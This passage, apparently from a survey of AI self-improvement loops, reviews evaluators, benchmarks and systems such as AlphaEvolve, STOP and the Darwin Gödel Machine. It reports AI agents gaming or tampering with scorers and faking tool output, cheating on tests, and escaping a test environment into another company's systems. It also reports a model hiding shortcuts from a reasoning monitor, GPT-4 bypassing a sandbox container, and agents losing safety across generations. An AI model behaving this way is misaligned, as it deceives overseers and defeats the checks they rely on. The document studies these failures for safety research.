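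Lightman and colleagues, whose work set off much of the research on this question, found that scoring the steps worked better than scoring the result. Their method also needed people to label individual steps, which took a great deal of effort. Chen and colleagues compare correcting a procedure to a capital cost and checking results to a running cost. Checking results takes almost no effort, but the benefit is largely confined to the current problem. Correcting a procedure takes a lot of effort, but the correction then helps with every later problem that has the same structure.

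Grading the steps of a solution doesn't by itself make an evaluator more trustworthy, because something still has to grade each step. An AI judge still has its usual weaknesses when it does this, and it may mark down a valid method for being unfamiliar. Only a proof checker removes the choice between grading the steps and grading just the final answer, because it has to verify every step before it can accept the result.

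### Can a loop do without outside evidence?

A model that could reliably correct itself would make most of these evaluators unnecessary. This looked plausible in 2023 because several systems had shown a model drafting, criticising and revising its own answers. Huang and colleagues (2023) then found that language models largely could not correct their own reasoning without external feedback, and that asking them to try could make their answers worse. According to Chen and colleagues, the field responded to this finding, and almost every new system in their survey that revises its answers now bases its criticism on something outside the model, such as a search result or a program's output.

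Liu and colleagues note that revision improves results when something reliably identifies the error, which suggests that models have more trouble finding mistakes than repairing them. Self-revision is also useful for changes that don't depend on finding mistakes. In a study of literary translation across nine models and seven language pairs, revising improved fluency, style and terminology, but gave smaller and less consistent gains in faithfulness to the original.

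In *The Mirror Loop*, DeVilling (2025) tested how much models change their answers when they repeatedly criticise and revise their own work. Three small models, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, worked on arithmetic, code, explanations and reflective questions. In each of ten rounds, the model received its previous answer with an instruction to improve it. With no outside check, the share of the text that changed between rounds fell by 55 per cent, from 0.193 in the first two rounds to 0.087 in rounds six and seven. In separate runs, the model received one outside check at round three, such as a calculation or fact, and the share rose by 28 per cent, from 0.148 at round two to 0.190 at round four.

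Chen and colleagues treat this as a direct demonstration that a loop without outside evidence stops making progress and that a single check restarts progress. The experiment supports the first claim better than the second. Accuracy on the arithmetic and code tasks stayed flat or fell slightly over the unchecked rounds, so the models were editing less without getting better. This is stronger evidence than the falling rate of change alone, since a model should also stop editing once it has found the right answer. The 28 per cent rise, however, is in the amount of edited text. A model that has just received a new fact will naturally rewrite something to include it, and DeVilling reports no matching rise in accuracy.

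The instructions may also have exaggerated the effect, because they told the models not to add new information except at the check. The fall ranged from 37 per cent for Gemini to 84 per cent for Claude. All three models date from 2024 and were small even then.

In a method called Self-Verified Distillation, a model answers questions that have no answer key, checks its own answers, and trains on those that pass. Chen and colleagues report that this improved performance in mathematics, science and coding without tools or an outside teacher. One explanation is that the training makes the model more consistent at things it could already do. A model that gets a type of problem right seven times in ten can learn to do so nine times in ten without learning anything new about the world. If this is correct, the gains should stop once the model reliably performs at its existing best, but researchers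 have not established where that point lies.

Developers can also supply the outside signal earlier, during training. Some now train models to revise their own work and reward them when the revision is correct. A model trained this way may correct itself quite well in use without an evaluator, because it learned to do so from an evaluator's feedback. Huang and colleagues' result is therefore a poor guide to what a current model can do alone, but it is more useful for judging what a loop needs to keep improving after the benefit of that training has run out.

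### Judging research proposals

An AI system that does AI research has to decide which experiments are worth running. Proof checkers and test suites can't determine that in advance, and people usually rely on judgement. Researchers have begun to test whether models can judge this too, and the results depend heavily on which part of the judgement they test.

Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) built *SoundnessBench* to test whether models can recognise a badly designed study before anyone runs it. They took papers submitted between 2022 and 2026 to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and reconstructed the research proposal behind each one, without the results. They labelled each proposal sound or weak based on the soundness scores that the conference's reviewers had given the paper, and excluded papers with middling scores or divided reviewers. The benchmark contains 1,099 proposals, 641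 sound and 458 weak.

Twelve models then judged the proposals. On average, they approved 91.8 per cent of the sound ones and 74.0 per cent of the weak ones. A laboratory that screened this set with an average model would approve about 927 proposals. About 37 per cent of those would be weak, compared with 42 per cent of the whole set, so the screening would achieve very little.

Ho and colleagues also tried a stricter prompt that told the models to reject anything not clearly strong. Approvals of weak proposals fell to 19.9 per cent, but the models approved only 36.2 per cent of the sound ones. GPT-5.4, the best of the twelve models under the ordinary prompt, rejected every proposal under the stricter one, while Claude Opus 4.6 became more accurate overall. A prompt can change the threshold for approval, but it doesn't reliably make a model better at telling sound proposals from weak ones.

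The reviewers had read the complete papers, including the results, so their marks might reflect things that no one could have known from the proposals. To check this, twelve machine-learning researchers judged 327 of the proposals from the same text the models were given. The models still approved 64.8 per cent of the proposals these researchers judged weak. The models' approvals did depend on content. When Ho and colleagues inserted experiments that plainly could not test the hypothesis into 100 sound proposals, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77 per cent to 1 per cent, though it missed subtler flaws. Because only one researcher judged each proposal, the study does not show how well people would do on the same task. Stronger models have also appeared since.

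Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, did include a human comparison. They asked which of two AI safety proposals is better, not just whether a plan is sound. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident and had scored the two at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Other researchers agreed with those choices an estimated 77 per cent of the time, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 per cent of the time.

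With only 92 pairs, random guessing would often score between 45 and 55 per cent, and would occasionally reach 60. Fable 5 was the only model to score above what guessing would explain, and the margin was narrow. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leaders on general agent benchmarks at the time.

Some of the failures look superficial. Baig and colleagues found that reversing the order of the two proposals could shift a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although they were instructed not to. Fable 5 agreed with the experts on 69 per cent of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions but, by subtraction, on only about four of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. Better prompting or training might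 remove habits like these without improving the model's judgment of research.

The human figure of 77 per cent needs as much care as the models' figures, because it describes clear cases. Before the discussions, and before Baig and colleagues selected the confident judgements, the experts agreed with one another only 53 per cent of the time, barely above chance. The estimate also combines scores from different people, because often no single second researcher had scored both proposals in a pair. On the 50 pairs where the same second researcher had scored both, agreement was 83 per cent. Each researcher had 90 minutes for about fifteen proposals before the discussion, and a reader of the *TASTE* post on the forum LessWrong doubted that either the people or the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. The labels also don't record how the research would have turned out, so a model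 that was right to disagree with the experts would lose marks.

Models look much stronger once someone has chosen the problem and they can learn from experiments. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model designed the experiments, a separate coding agent ran them, and the model used the results to decide what to try next. Sherburn compared each model with the best attempt by a human expert on the same problem. The best model, Opus 5.5, needed a little under half as much experimental computing as the experts to reach the same score, an advantage of 2.3 times. This estimate is imprecise because there were only eight problems, and the plausible range is 1.15 to 4.37.

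This fits the pattern Chen and colleagues observed. In *TasteVal* every experiment returns a score, whereas the models in *SoundnessBench* and *TASTE* had to make their judgments from a text. The three studies used different models and different tasks, though, so the contrast is suggestive at most.

*TasteVal* also shows how much the scoring function matters. If performance is measured by how little computing a model needs to match a given score, it has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. If it is measured by the final score, it has doubled about every 14.6 months throughout. A forecaster could use the same experiments to argue either that AI research ability has suddenly accelerated or that it has not.

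### Noticing a better question

All these tests begin with a problem or proposal that somebody has given the model. Chen and colleagues separate judging a proposed direction from deciding which directions to consider. A loop built to make a tutoring program score higher on an algebra exam might have a reliable evaluator and predict very well which of a hundred proposals will raise the score. But if the students' difficulty is that they cannot read the questions, none of the proposals may mention it, and the loop will go on improving the algebra. A better evaluator of the same kind would not help, because it can only score the candidates it receives.

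Chen and colleagues cite work on research agents that keep records of earlier failures. On open-ended tasks, these records sped up progress but could also keep a capable agent from looking beyond what the previous run had tried.

The ability to find questions is hard to measure because there is no answer key for questions that nobody has asked. One approach is to look at what researchers do next. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu et al., 2026) gave six models the literature as it stood in 2025, had them write more than 90,000 proposals across four research areas, and compared the proposals with work published in 2026. The models matched the researchers' broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. *TastyBench* instead asked models to predict which papers would gain citations fastest. They did badly, but *TastyBench* suggests that citations may be a flawed measure of a project's worth.

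Both benchmarks score models against what the research community later did. This is a sensible way to test whether a model's judgment matches that of working researchers, but it works poorly for detecting whether the model has found something they missed. If a model had proposed the best question of 2026 and nobody had pursued it, *IdeaTaste* would have counted the proposal as a miss.

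## How an improvement signal fails when it is optimised repeatedly

An evaluator that is accurate enough for a single comparison can still be too inaccurate for a loop that uses it thousands of times. Each round keeps whatever scored highest, so the evaluator's errors accumulate along with the real improvements. These errors have several causes, and a remedy for one often doesn't address another.

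### Luck in a noisy score

In the earlier example of fifty rewritten coding agents, none of the rewrites made a difference, so the whole apparent gain was luck. Usually some changes help. Suppose a loop tries 100 changes whose true gains average zero and have a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 1 point. Measurement adds random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the gains and errors are independent and both follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, we can calculate the expected result in three steps.

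1. Independent variances add, so the measured gains have a variance of 1² + 2² = 5 and a standard deviation of √5, or about 2.24.
2. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The winner therefore measures about 2.51 × 2.24 = 5.6 points.
3. True gains account for one fifth of the variance, so on average one fifth of a measured gain is real. The winner is truly worth about 5.6 ÷ 5 = 1.1 points.

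The other 4.5 points are luck, and there is about a one in nine chance that the winner is worse than the version it replaces. A fresh test shows the problem because luck doesn't carry over, so the winner's new score will average 1.1. But a single fresh score has its own error of 2 points, and reducing that to half a point takes the average of 16 tests.

| Changes tried | Measurements of each | Winner's measured gain | Winner's true gain |
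|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 5.6 | 1.1 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 8.6 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 4 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 16 | 2.8 | 2.2 |

Trying more changes raises the measured gain much faster than the true one. Measuring 100 changes 16 times each takes 1,600 measurements and finds a better change than measuring 10,000 changes once each. The exaggeration also adds up over repeated rounds, so summing the winning scores from ten rounds like the one in the top row would give a gain of 56 points for a system that was about 11 points better.

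Real edits may be worse than this example assumes, because most random changes to a working program do harm. If the average change lowered performance by one point, the winner's measured gain would be 4.6 points, but its true gain would be only about 0.1.

Some published results don't include a test on new tasks. According to the essay *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the HarnessX system rewrote agents' harnesses and improved the agents by 14.5 per cent on average, but its developers measured every gain on the same tasks they had used to guide the rewriting. Some of the gain may well be real, but those figures don't show how much.

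### When a learned score stops tracking quality

Repeating a measurement can show that a high score was luck, but it can't reveal a mistake that the evaluator makes every time. Reward models, which learn to predict what answers people prefer, can make such mistakes. For example, a reward model may have learned from its training examples that longer answers tend to be better, which is reasonable for answers like those examples. A loop that searches for high scores will produce answers unlike those examples, including very long ones that score well but are useless.

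Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They let a large reward model stand in for people, because human judgements are expensive, and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. They then optimised a language model's answers against a small reward model and tracked both scores. The small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose, peaked and fell. When the optimisation consisted of generating many answers and keeping the one with the highest score, true quality followed this curve:

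$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

*R* is the gain in true quality, and *d* measures how far optimisation has moved the answers from those of the original model. *d* is the square root of the KL divergence (a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions). α (alpha) is how fast quality improves at first, and β (beta) is how fast the reward model's errors reduce the gain. Quality peaks at *d* = α/2β, and the gain returns to zero at *d* = α/β. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, for example, the gain peaks at 2.5 when *d* is 5 and returns to zero when *d* is 10.

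Later work found a related problem in loops where a model teaches itself. In some methods, a copy of the model that has seen extra information, such as a hint, teaches a copy that hasn't, called the student. Chen and colleagues cite an analysis that found the training signal concentrated in the teacher's style. A teacher with a hint writes shorter, more direct text, and copying that style could destabilise training or make the student's answers drastically shorter.

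Over-optimisation appears as a growing gap between the reward model's score and an independent measure of quality. Developers can stop training early, penalise the model for moving far from its starting point, or collect new human judgements on its current answers. To stop at the right time, they need the independent measure, because the reward model's score doesn't show when quality has peaked. Keeping the model close to its starting point also conflicts with the aim of a loop meant to keep improving over many generations.

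### Gaming the score

An agent that can run code can also interfere with the measurement of its performance. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites itself, raised its score on a programming benchmark from 20 to 50 per cent. Its logs also showed it faking tool output and tampering with markers used in its scoring. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* argues that the result is still valid because the developers kept verification outside the loop, under human control. The essay also describes an agent on another benchmark that deliberately built a failing solver so that the error messages would reveal the answers.

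A model can game a feedback signal without tampering with it. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) gave seven leading models hand-written memories of past work in sales, service, medicine and finance, including the feedback each action had received. In more than 60 per cent of cases, models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated actions that had earned good feedback, to the detriment of the user or the business. For instance, a customer-service agent offered refunds that nobody had requested.

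Rates of cheating vary widely between current models. The security start-up Gray Swan publishes safety test results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, including the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. In December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of the 20 models, at 0.8 per cent. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 per cent of runs and the older Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent, as Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

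Gray Swan defines cheating broadly, including both tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary to finish a job. In one of its examples, an agent that was supposed to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was using. That is bad behaviour, but it would not necessarily corrupt an improvement signal.

A low rate of cheating is less reassuring in a loop than in ordinary use. If each attempt has an independent 0.8 per cent chance of involving a cheat, 100 attempts have about a 55 per cent chance of including at least one. The cheat may also get the highest score, in which case the acceptance rule will keep it and the next round will build on it.

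*The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that stronger models cheat more often and more subtly. Cheating does not simply increase with model strength in Gray Swan's ranking, where the seven lowest rates all belong to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including some of the strongest available. But subtle cheating is harder to count, so a low measured rate is weaker evidence of honesty for a strong model than for a weak one. Strong models can also do more damage when they cheat. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

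Instructing models not to cheat reduces cheating but does not eliminate it. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 records. With no warning against cheating, the models passed 41.5 per cent of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1 per cent honestly. The strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviours and threatened automatic failure, cut the tendency to cheat from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent. Eight models still obtained passes by cheating, and in four the instructions increased cheating. Models also searched the web less and probed the test's own infrastructure more. Auditing finds such cases, but a loop that produces thousands of candidates may produce them faster than people can read the records.

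Learning to game a test may also change how a model behaves elsewhere. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which models that learned to game their training rewards later misbehaved more broadly as agents. If that holds outside the training set-ups studied, removing the faulty test afterwards would not undo the broader misbehaviour.

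### Penalising the reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can read it for signs of cheating. An obvious remedy is to penalise a model when its reasoning mentions a shortcut. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small Google training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well.

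According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), wording associated with shortcuts fell by 61 per cent over the run, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves rose by 26 per cent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

If the number of shortcuts increased in proportion to the signs of them, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent shortcuts would then have roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to 46, while a monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown a large improvement.

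The model could avoid the penalty by giving up the shortcut, which would also have meant losing any reward it brought, or by leaving the shortcut out of its reasoning. In a comparable run where the grader no longer had access to the reasoning, the wording stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. These results come from one small run and one comparison, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger models.

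Dragan and Popa use the case to illustrate why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Leaving the reasoning unpenalised keeps it useful for spotting shortcuts but does not remove them, so developers still have to repair the test or penalise the shortcut where it appears in the solution.

### Errors that generator and judge share

A judge is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the system it judges. Suppose a model gets 20 of 100 questions wrong, and a judge accepts all 80 right answers. If the judge also accepts one in ten of the wrong answers, 2 of the 82 accepted answers are wrong. If the judge is a copy of the model and accepts eight in ten of the wrong answers because it makes the same mistakes, 16 of the 96 accepted answers are wrong. Adding a second judge that independently accepts one in ten wrong answers would reduce the 2 errors to about 0.2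 on average, but a second copy of the model would accept the same 16 wrong answers as the first.

Training makes this worse when the reward depends on confidence. Chen and colleagues cite work by Tan and colleagues showing that such rewards over-reward mistakes the model makes with high confidence, so the loop reinforces them. They describe the same pattern in models that answer questions about images, where a reward for consistency can train the model to give consistent answers without using the image.

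The warning sign is that the generator and judge agree more often without a matching improvement on an outside check. The usual remedy is to use a judge from a different model family. Gong and colleagues point out that this does not guarantee independence, because different models may have learned the same biases from shared training data. A developer can test for shared biases by counting how often the original judge and the new one accept the same known wrong answers. An answer key, an experiment or a proof checker gives better protection where one exists.

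### Training on the loop's own output

When a model trains on text that a model wrote, rare material tends to disappear. Suppose one sentence in a thousand in the original data is about an obscure subject. If the model reproduces that frequency exactly and writes 1,000 sentences for its successor, the chance that none of them are about the subject is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37 per cent. If none are, a successor trained only on those sentences cannot learn the subject, and neither can later models trained only on its output.

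Shumailov and colleagues (2024) demonstrated *model collapse* in a *Nature* paper. Models trained repeatedly on their own output first lost the rare parts of the original data and eventually degenerated. An average score can miss the early loss because common cases dominate the score. Tests of rare cases and measures of variety are more likely to catch it.

Researchers disagree about how much outside data prevents collapse. Chen and colleagues summarise an argument by Zenil that degeneration follows if the share of outside information shrinks towards zero. But *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) found that models avoided collapse when each generation trained on the original human data plus all the synthetic data so far. The human share still shrinks under this method. It falls to a tenth of the total after nine batches of synthetic data, if each is as large as the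 original dataset.

The two results may concern different quantities. A fixed stock of human data kept in every round might still limit drift even as its share falls, whereas a loop that discards the old data has nothing to limit drift. "Outside information" also includes more than human text. A proof checker that rejects false proofs adds information the model did not have, even if the model wrote every proof.

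Chen and colleagues conclude that purely closed loops degrade, but that no practical system has to be purely closed. Nobody has established how much outside information a loop needs to avoid degrading, or how much a proof checker's verdict helps compared with a page of human writing, so for now developers have to test each loop to find out.

When a model sets its own tasks, the tasks can become less varied even if every one has a reliable answer. In systems such as R-Zero, one copy of a model proposes problems and another solves them, and the proposer earns a reward for problems at the edge of the solver's ability. The proposer may find one narrow type of problem that reliably earns this reward and keep producing it, so the solver gets better at that type and learns little else.

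Chen and colleagues cite several forms of this narrowing. Two models left in open-ended conversation drifted towards the same few patterns, whatever the starting topic. In some training runs, the share of problems a model solved at the first attempt rose and then collapsed, even though the kinds of task had not changed. Counting the distinct types of task can reveal the problem, and so can testing the model on held-out tasks from a different source.

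Developers can mix in outside tasks, or have several groups of models set and mark one another's problems. They can also reward novelty, but a novelty score is itself a learned or hand-written signal, so a proposer could raise its score by changing only the names and numbers in the same problem.

### A sound loop with an outdated goal

The loop in the earlier tutoring example had the wrong goal from the start, but a good goal can also go out of date. A laboratory might set a loop to make a certain kind of model train faster, then stop using that kind of model six months later. Training times will keep falling, and every new test will confirm that the gains are real, but the laboratory will no longer have a use for them.

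Chen and colleagues call this *frame lock-in*. They argue that the loop's own measurements can reveal shared errors, collapse and lost variety, but not an outdated goal. They seem right about the goal, but they seem to overstate how well the loop can detect shared errors, because a mistake that the generator and judge both make confidently produces the same measurements as a correct answer.

The usual safeguard is for people outside the loop to review the goal regularly. But these reviewers tend to let what is easy to measure displace what is important, which Chen and colleagues call the McNamara fallacy, citing a position paper on AI scientists. Reviewers would do better to begin by asking what the laboratory would do differently if the loop succeeded completely than by looking at a chart that has risen for six months.

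### Safety lost between generations

If the acceptance rule scores only capability, it can accept a version that is more capable but less safe. In a September 2026 survey of "evolutionary safety", Gong and colleagues call the result *safety-property erosion*, in which successive updates weaken a previously reliable constraint even as performance improves.

They offer a way to measure whether selection itself favours risk. Give each candidate *k* a risk $r_k$, measured under the same fixed conditions. Let $q_k$ be its share of the proposals and $p_k$ its share of the candidates that the loop accepts. The shift in risk due to selection is

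$$\Delta = \sum_k p_k r_k - \sum_k q_k r_k$$

In one example, a loop proposes two candidates equally often. One takes harmful actions in 10 per cent of cases and the other in 30 per cent, so the average risk is 20 per cent. A rule that always picks the more harmful candidate, perhaps because it finishes more tasks, raises the risk by 10 percentage points to 30 per cent. Calculating this increase requires keeping and testing the rejected candidates.

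An agent can become less safe even when its self-improvement loop includes only harmless tasks. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents save lessons from harmless tasks, without changing the underlying weights, and then gave them harmful requests. Across seven models and three benchmarks, the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose in all 21 comparisons, by 1.8 to 14 percentage points. With GPT-4o on a web-browsing benchmark, it rose from 37 to 50 per cent.

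The lessons described how to get things done but didn't cover when to refuse. Zhao and colleagues tested whether the longer prompt alone was the cause by replacing the lessons with extra instructions of the same length, and the rates stayed close to their original levels. In experiments where agents kept adding lessons as they worked, safety did not recover by itself. Lessons about refusing helped, but they also made agents refuse harmless requests.

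Shao and colleagues found a larger drop in a coding agent built on a version of Alibaba's Qwen3. The agent worked through a standard set of programming problems three times and summarised useful strategies from its attempts. Afterwards, the share of requests for harmful code that it refused fell from 99.4 to 54.4 per cent, and the share it completed successfully rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent.

Training a model's weights can also make it less safe. Shao and colleagues trained two small models on coding tasks the models had set themselves, and tested their safety every ten steps for 200 steps. Safety fell gradually, which suggests that the loss built up during training rather than came from one bad update. The models in both studies are now old, and current models may start out safer, but the acceptance rules that allowed the decline are still common.

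The skills an agent saves can also spread harm. In *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), agents saved reusable skills while alternating between harmful and harmless tasks. Saving skills improved performance on the harmless tasks in 15 of 21 combinations of agent and learning method, but increased harm on the harmful tasks in 17. In 15 combinations, the harm carried over into a later session that contained only harmless tasks. A developer who ranked the methods by performance alone would have missed the harm.

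Mao and colleagues also tested a remedy that checks skills both when the agent saves them and when it reuses them. In one agent, this cut harm in the later session from 21.3 to 4.0 per cent. It barely affected performance on harmless tasks during learning. But it made the agent less useful in the later session, because deleting an unsafe step sometimes removed something the agent needed. A second version preserved more performance but prevented slightly less harm.

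Checking saved text may not be enough when the loop trains a successor. Gong and colleagues cite *Subliminal Learning*, in which models passed on traits through generated data that did not openly show them. A developer could therefore remove every visibly unsafe example and still produce a successor with the unwanted trait. Researchers have begun more basic work on what causes such traits. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

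The simplest protection is to add a safety test to the acceptance rule and reject any update that fails it, however capable the new version is. The test should compare each version with the original as well as with the one before it. If the rule allows a drop of one percentage point per update, the share of harmful requests the model refuses can fall from 99 to 79 per cent over 20 updates that all pass.

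A fixed test will miss new kinds of failure, and some models behave differently when they detect signs of a test. Once developers use a safety test to help choose which updates to keep, it is no longer a held-out test, so they need at least one other test whose results never influence that choice.

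## Improving a system inside a fixed sandbox

Many of the failures described so far are harder to detect when a loop can alter its own test, so most experiments on self-improvement prevent this. In a *fixed sandbox*, people set the tasks, evaluator, acceptance rule, budget and permissions before the run starts, and the system can't edit them during the run. It can still edit other things, sometimes including its own code.

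One can check whether a sandbox is fixed by listing the files and settings the system can write to and looking for any that affect its score or limits. Writing a limit into an instruction does not enforce it. *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023) studied a program that rewrites itself with the help of a language model. The researchers first put the program's budget in its own prompt, but later versions often dropped it in the name of "simplification". When nothing else enforced the budget, versions that ignored it scored higher, so the loop favoured them. The researchers eventually stated the budget in the description of the scoring function, which was not part of the code being revised.

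The program's code also contained a setting that kept the programs it tested inside a security container. GPT-4 appeared to bypass the container in 0.42 per cent of 10,000 rewrites, and adding a comment that forbade this made no significant difference. Anyone who claims that a sandbox is fixed should therefore be able to say what enforces it besides the system's cooperation.

### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, searches for better programs. A person gives it a description of the problem, a starting program and an evaluator, which is itself a program that scores any candidate. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) sets out the cycle that follows:

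1. AlphaEvolve picks some programs from its database, along with prompts.
2. Language models propose changes to the code.
3. AlphaEvolve compiles the changed programs and runs the evaluator on them.
4. It ranks the results and stores only the top-ranked programs that work correctly.

If the database kept only the best programs overall, they would soon become similar. AlphaEvolve therefore uses techniques from evolutionary computing to preserve variety. It can run several separate populations, or keep the best program of each kind, such as the best short one and the best long one.

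*Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) reports that AlphaEvolve's uses include data-centre scheduling, circuit design and matrix-multiplication *kernels*, which are small programs that each carry out one basic calculation on a chip. According to Google DeepMind's 2025 paper on AlphaEvolve, a new scheduling rule recovered an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing resources. The paper also reports that another run made a matrix-multiplication kernel 23 per cent faster on average, which cut the training time of Gemini, Google's family of language models, by 1 per cent.

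AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, so in this case Gemini helped shorten the training of its own successors. This feedback is weak. The models that propose changes stay the same during a run, and a faster kernel can affect them only after Google's engineers adopt it and train a new Gemini. The kernel makes training faster but does not by itself make the model better. If Google used all the time saved for more training, the next model would get about 1 per cent more. The 2025 paper describes the gains as moderate and says the feedback loop takes months.

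In 2026 engineers adapted AlphaEvolve to fully homomorphic encryption, a way of computing on data without decrypting it, on Google's AI chips. Mathematicians have also used it to look for new constructions. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) notes that the user typically supplies the evaluator.

Creating a good evaluator can be most of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve in mathematics, describes experts who spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead the system to valid solutions. The sandbox is fixed during each run, but people revise it between runs, so scores from different runs may not be comparable.

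### STOP

AlphaEvolve improves the program its user gives it, while STOP, a 2023 system, improves the program that does the improving.

It starts with a short *seed improver* written by people. This program takes another program and a scoring function, asks a language model for better versions, and returns the version with the highest score. To score an improver *I*, STOP runs it on a set of tasks and averages the scores of the programs it produces:

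$$\hat{u}(I) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(u,s)\in D} u\big(I(u, s, L)\big)$$

*D* is the set of tasks. Each task consists of a starting program *s* and a scoring function *u*, and *L* is the language model. STOP then gives the improver its own code as the program to improve, with $\hat{u}$ as the scoring function:

$$I_t = I_{t-1}(\hat{u}, I_{t-1}, L)$$

The result, $I_t$, is the improver for the next round, so the target is the improver itself. The language model never changes.

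Zelikman and colleagues tested this on a puzzle about strings of bits. A hidden subset of the bits determines each string's label, but some of the labels given are wrong, and the program must predict the labels of new strings. The average score on new instances rose over the first three rounds with GPT-4 but fell with two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. Only 12 per cent of the GPT-3.5 runs improved the score by at least 3 per cent.

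GPT-3.5 did slightly better than GPT-4 with the seed improver, at 65 per cent compared with 61, but it struggled to rewrite the improver. For example, it proposed replacing random pieces of text, which did little damage to a short solution but could break the longer improver. A model can therefore use an improver well without being able to improve it. All three models are now several generations old, so the experiment is weak evidence about which current models can improve an improver.

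The gains carried over from the puzzle to other tasks. Zelikman and colleagues tested an improver that GPT-4 had produced after four rounds on five other tasks, and it beat the seed improver on all of them. The gain ranged from 1.5 percentage points on an assignment problem to 54 points on a logic problem, where the score rose from 21.2 to 75.1 per cent. GPT-4 had rediscovered several standard search methods, such as keeping a shortlist of the best attempts and working on all of them.

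STOP keeps only one improver at a time, so a bad rewrite can damage the next round. It selects improvers by how well they improve other programs. Zelikman and colleagues point out that an improver that is better at improving other programs is not necessarily better at rewriting itself.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The proofs of improvement that the theoretical Gödel machine requires are practically impossible for a real AI system, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a benchmark and added an archive of earlier versions. Their system starts with one simple coding agent, which can run commands and edit files, and goes through 80 rounds:

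1. The system chooses a parent from the archive.
2. A separate language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the record of its attempts at a task, and writes a proposal for one general improvement.
3. The parent carries out the proposal on a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent attempts 10 benchmark tasks. If it does well enough, it gets more.
5. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

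The score mainly affects an agent's chance of becoming a parent. For agent *i*, this chance is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i - 0.5)}} \times \frac{1}{1+n_i}$$

where $\alpha_i$ is its score as a fraction and $n_i$ is the number of working children it already has. An agent that scores 0.5 and has four children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. An agent that scores only 0.3 but has no children gets 0.12, so it is slightly more likely to be the next parent. This rule gives neglected agents a chance. On the way to the best agent, two edits lowered the score, and a system that always kept the leader would have abandoned that line.

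The best agent had better tools for viewing and editing parts of files. It also made several attempts at a task and used a language model to choose among them. These changes raised the score on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source software projects, from 20 to 50 per cent. On the 50 Polyglot tasks used in the search, which are programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14 to 38 per cent.

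On the full Polyglot benchmark, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The starting agent did about equally well on the full benchmark and on the 50-task subset, so the smaller rise on the full benchmark suggests that nearly a third of the gain on the subset came from luck or from fitting those 50 tasks too closely.

Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the system with parts removed. The Polyglot figures are for the smaller set of tasks.

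| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, always edits the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Always edits the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |

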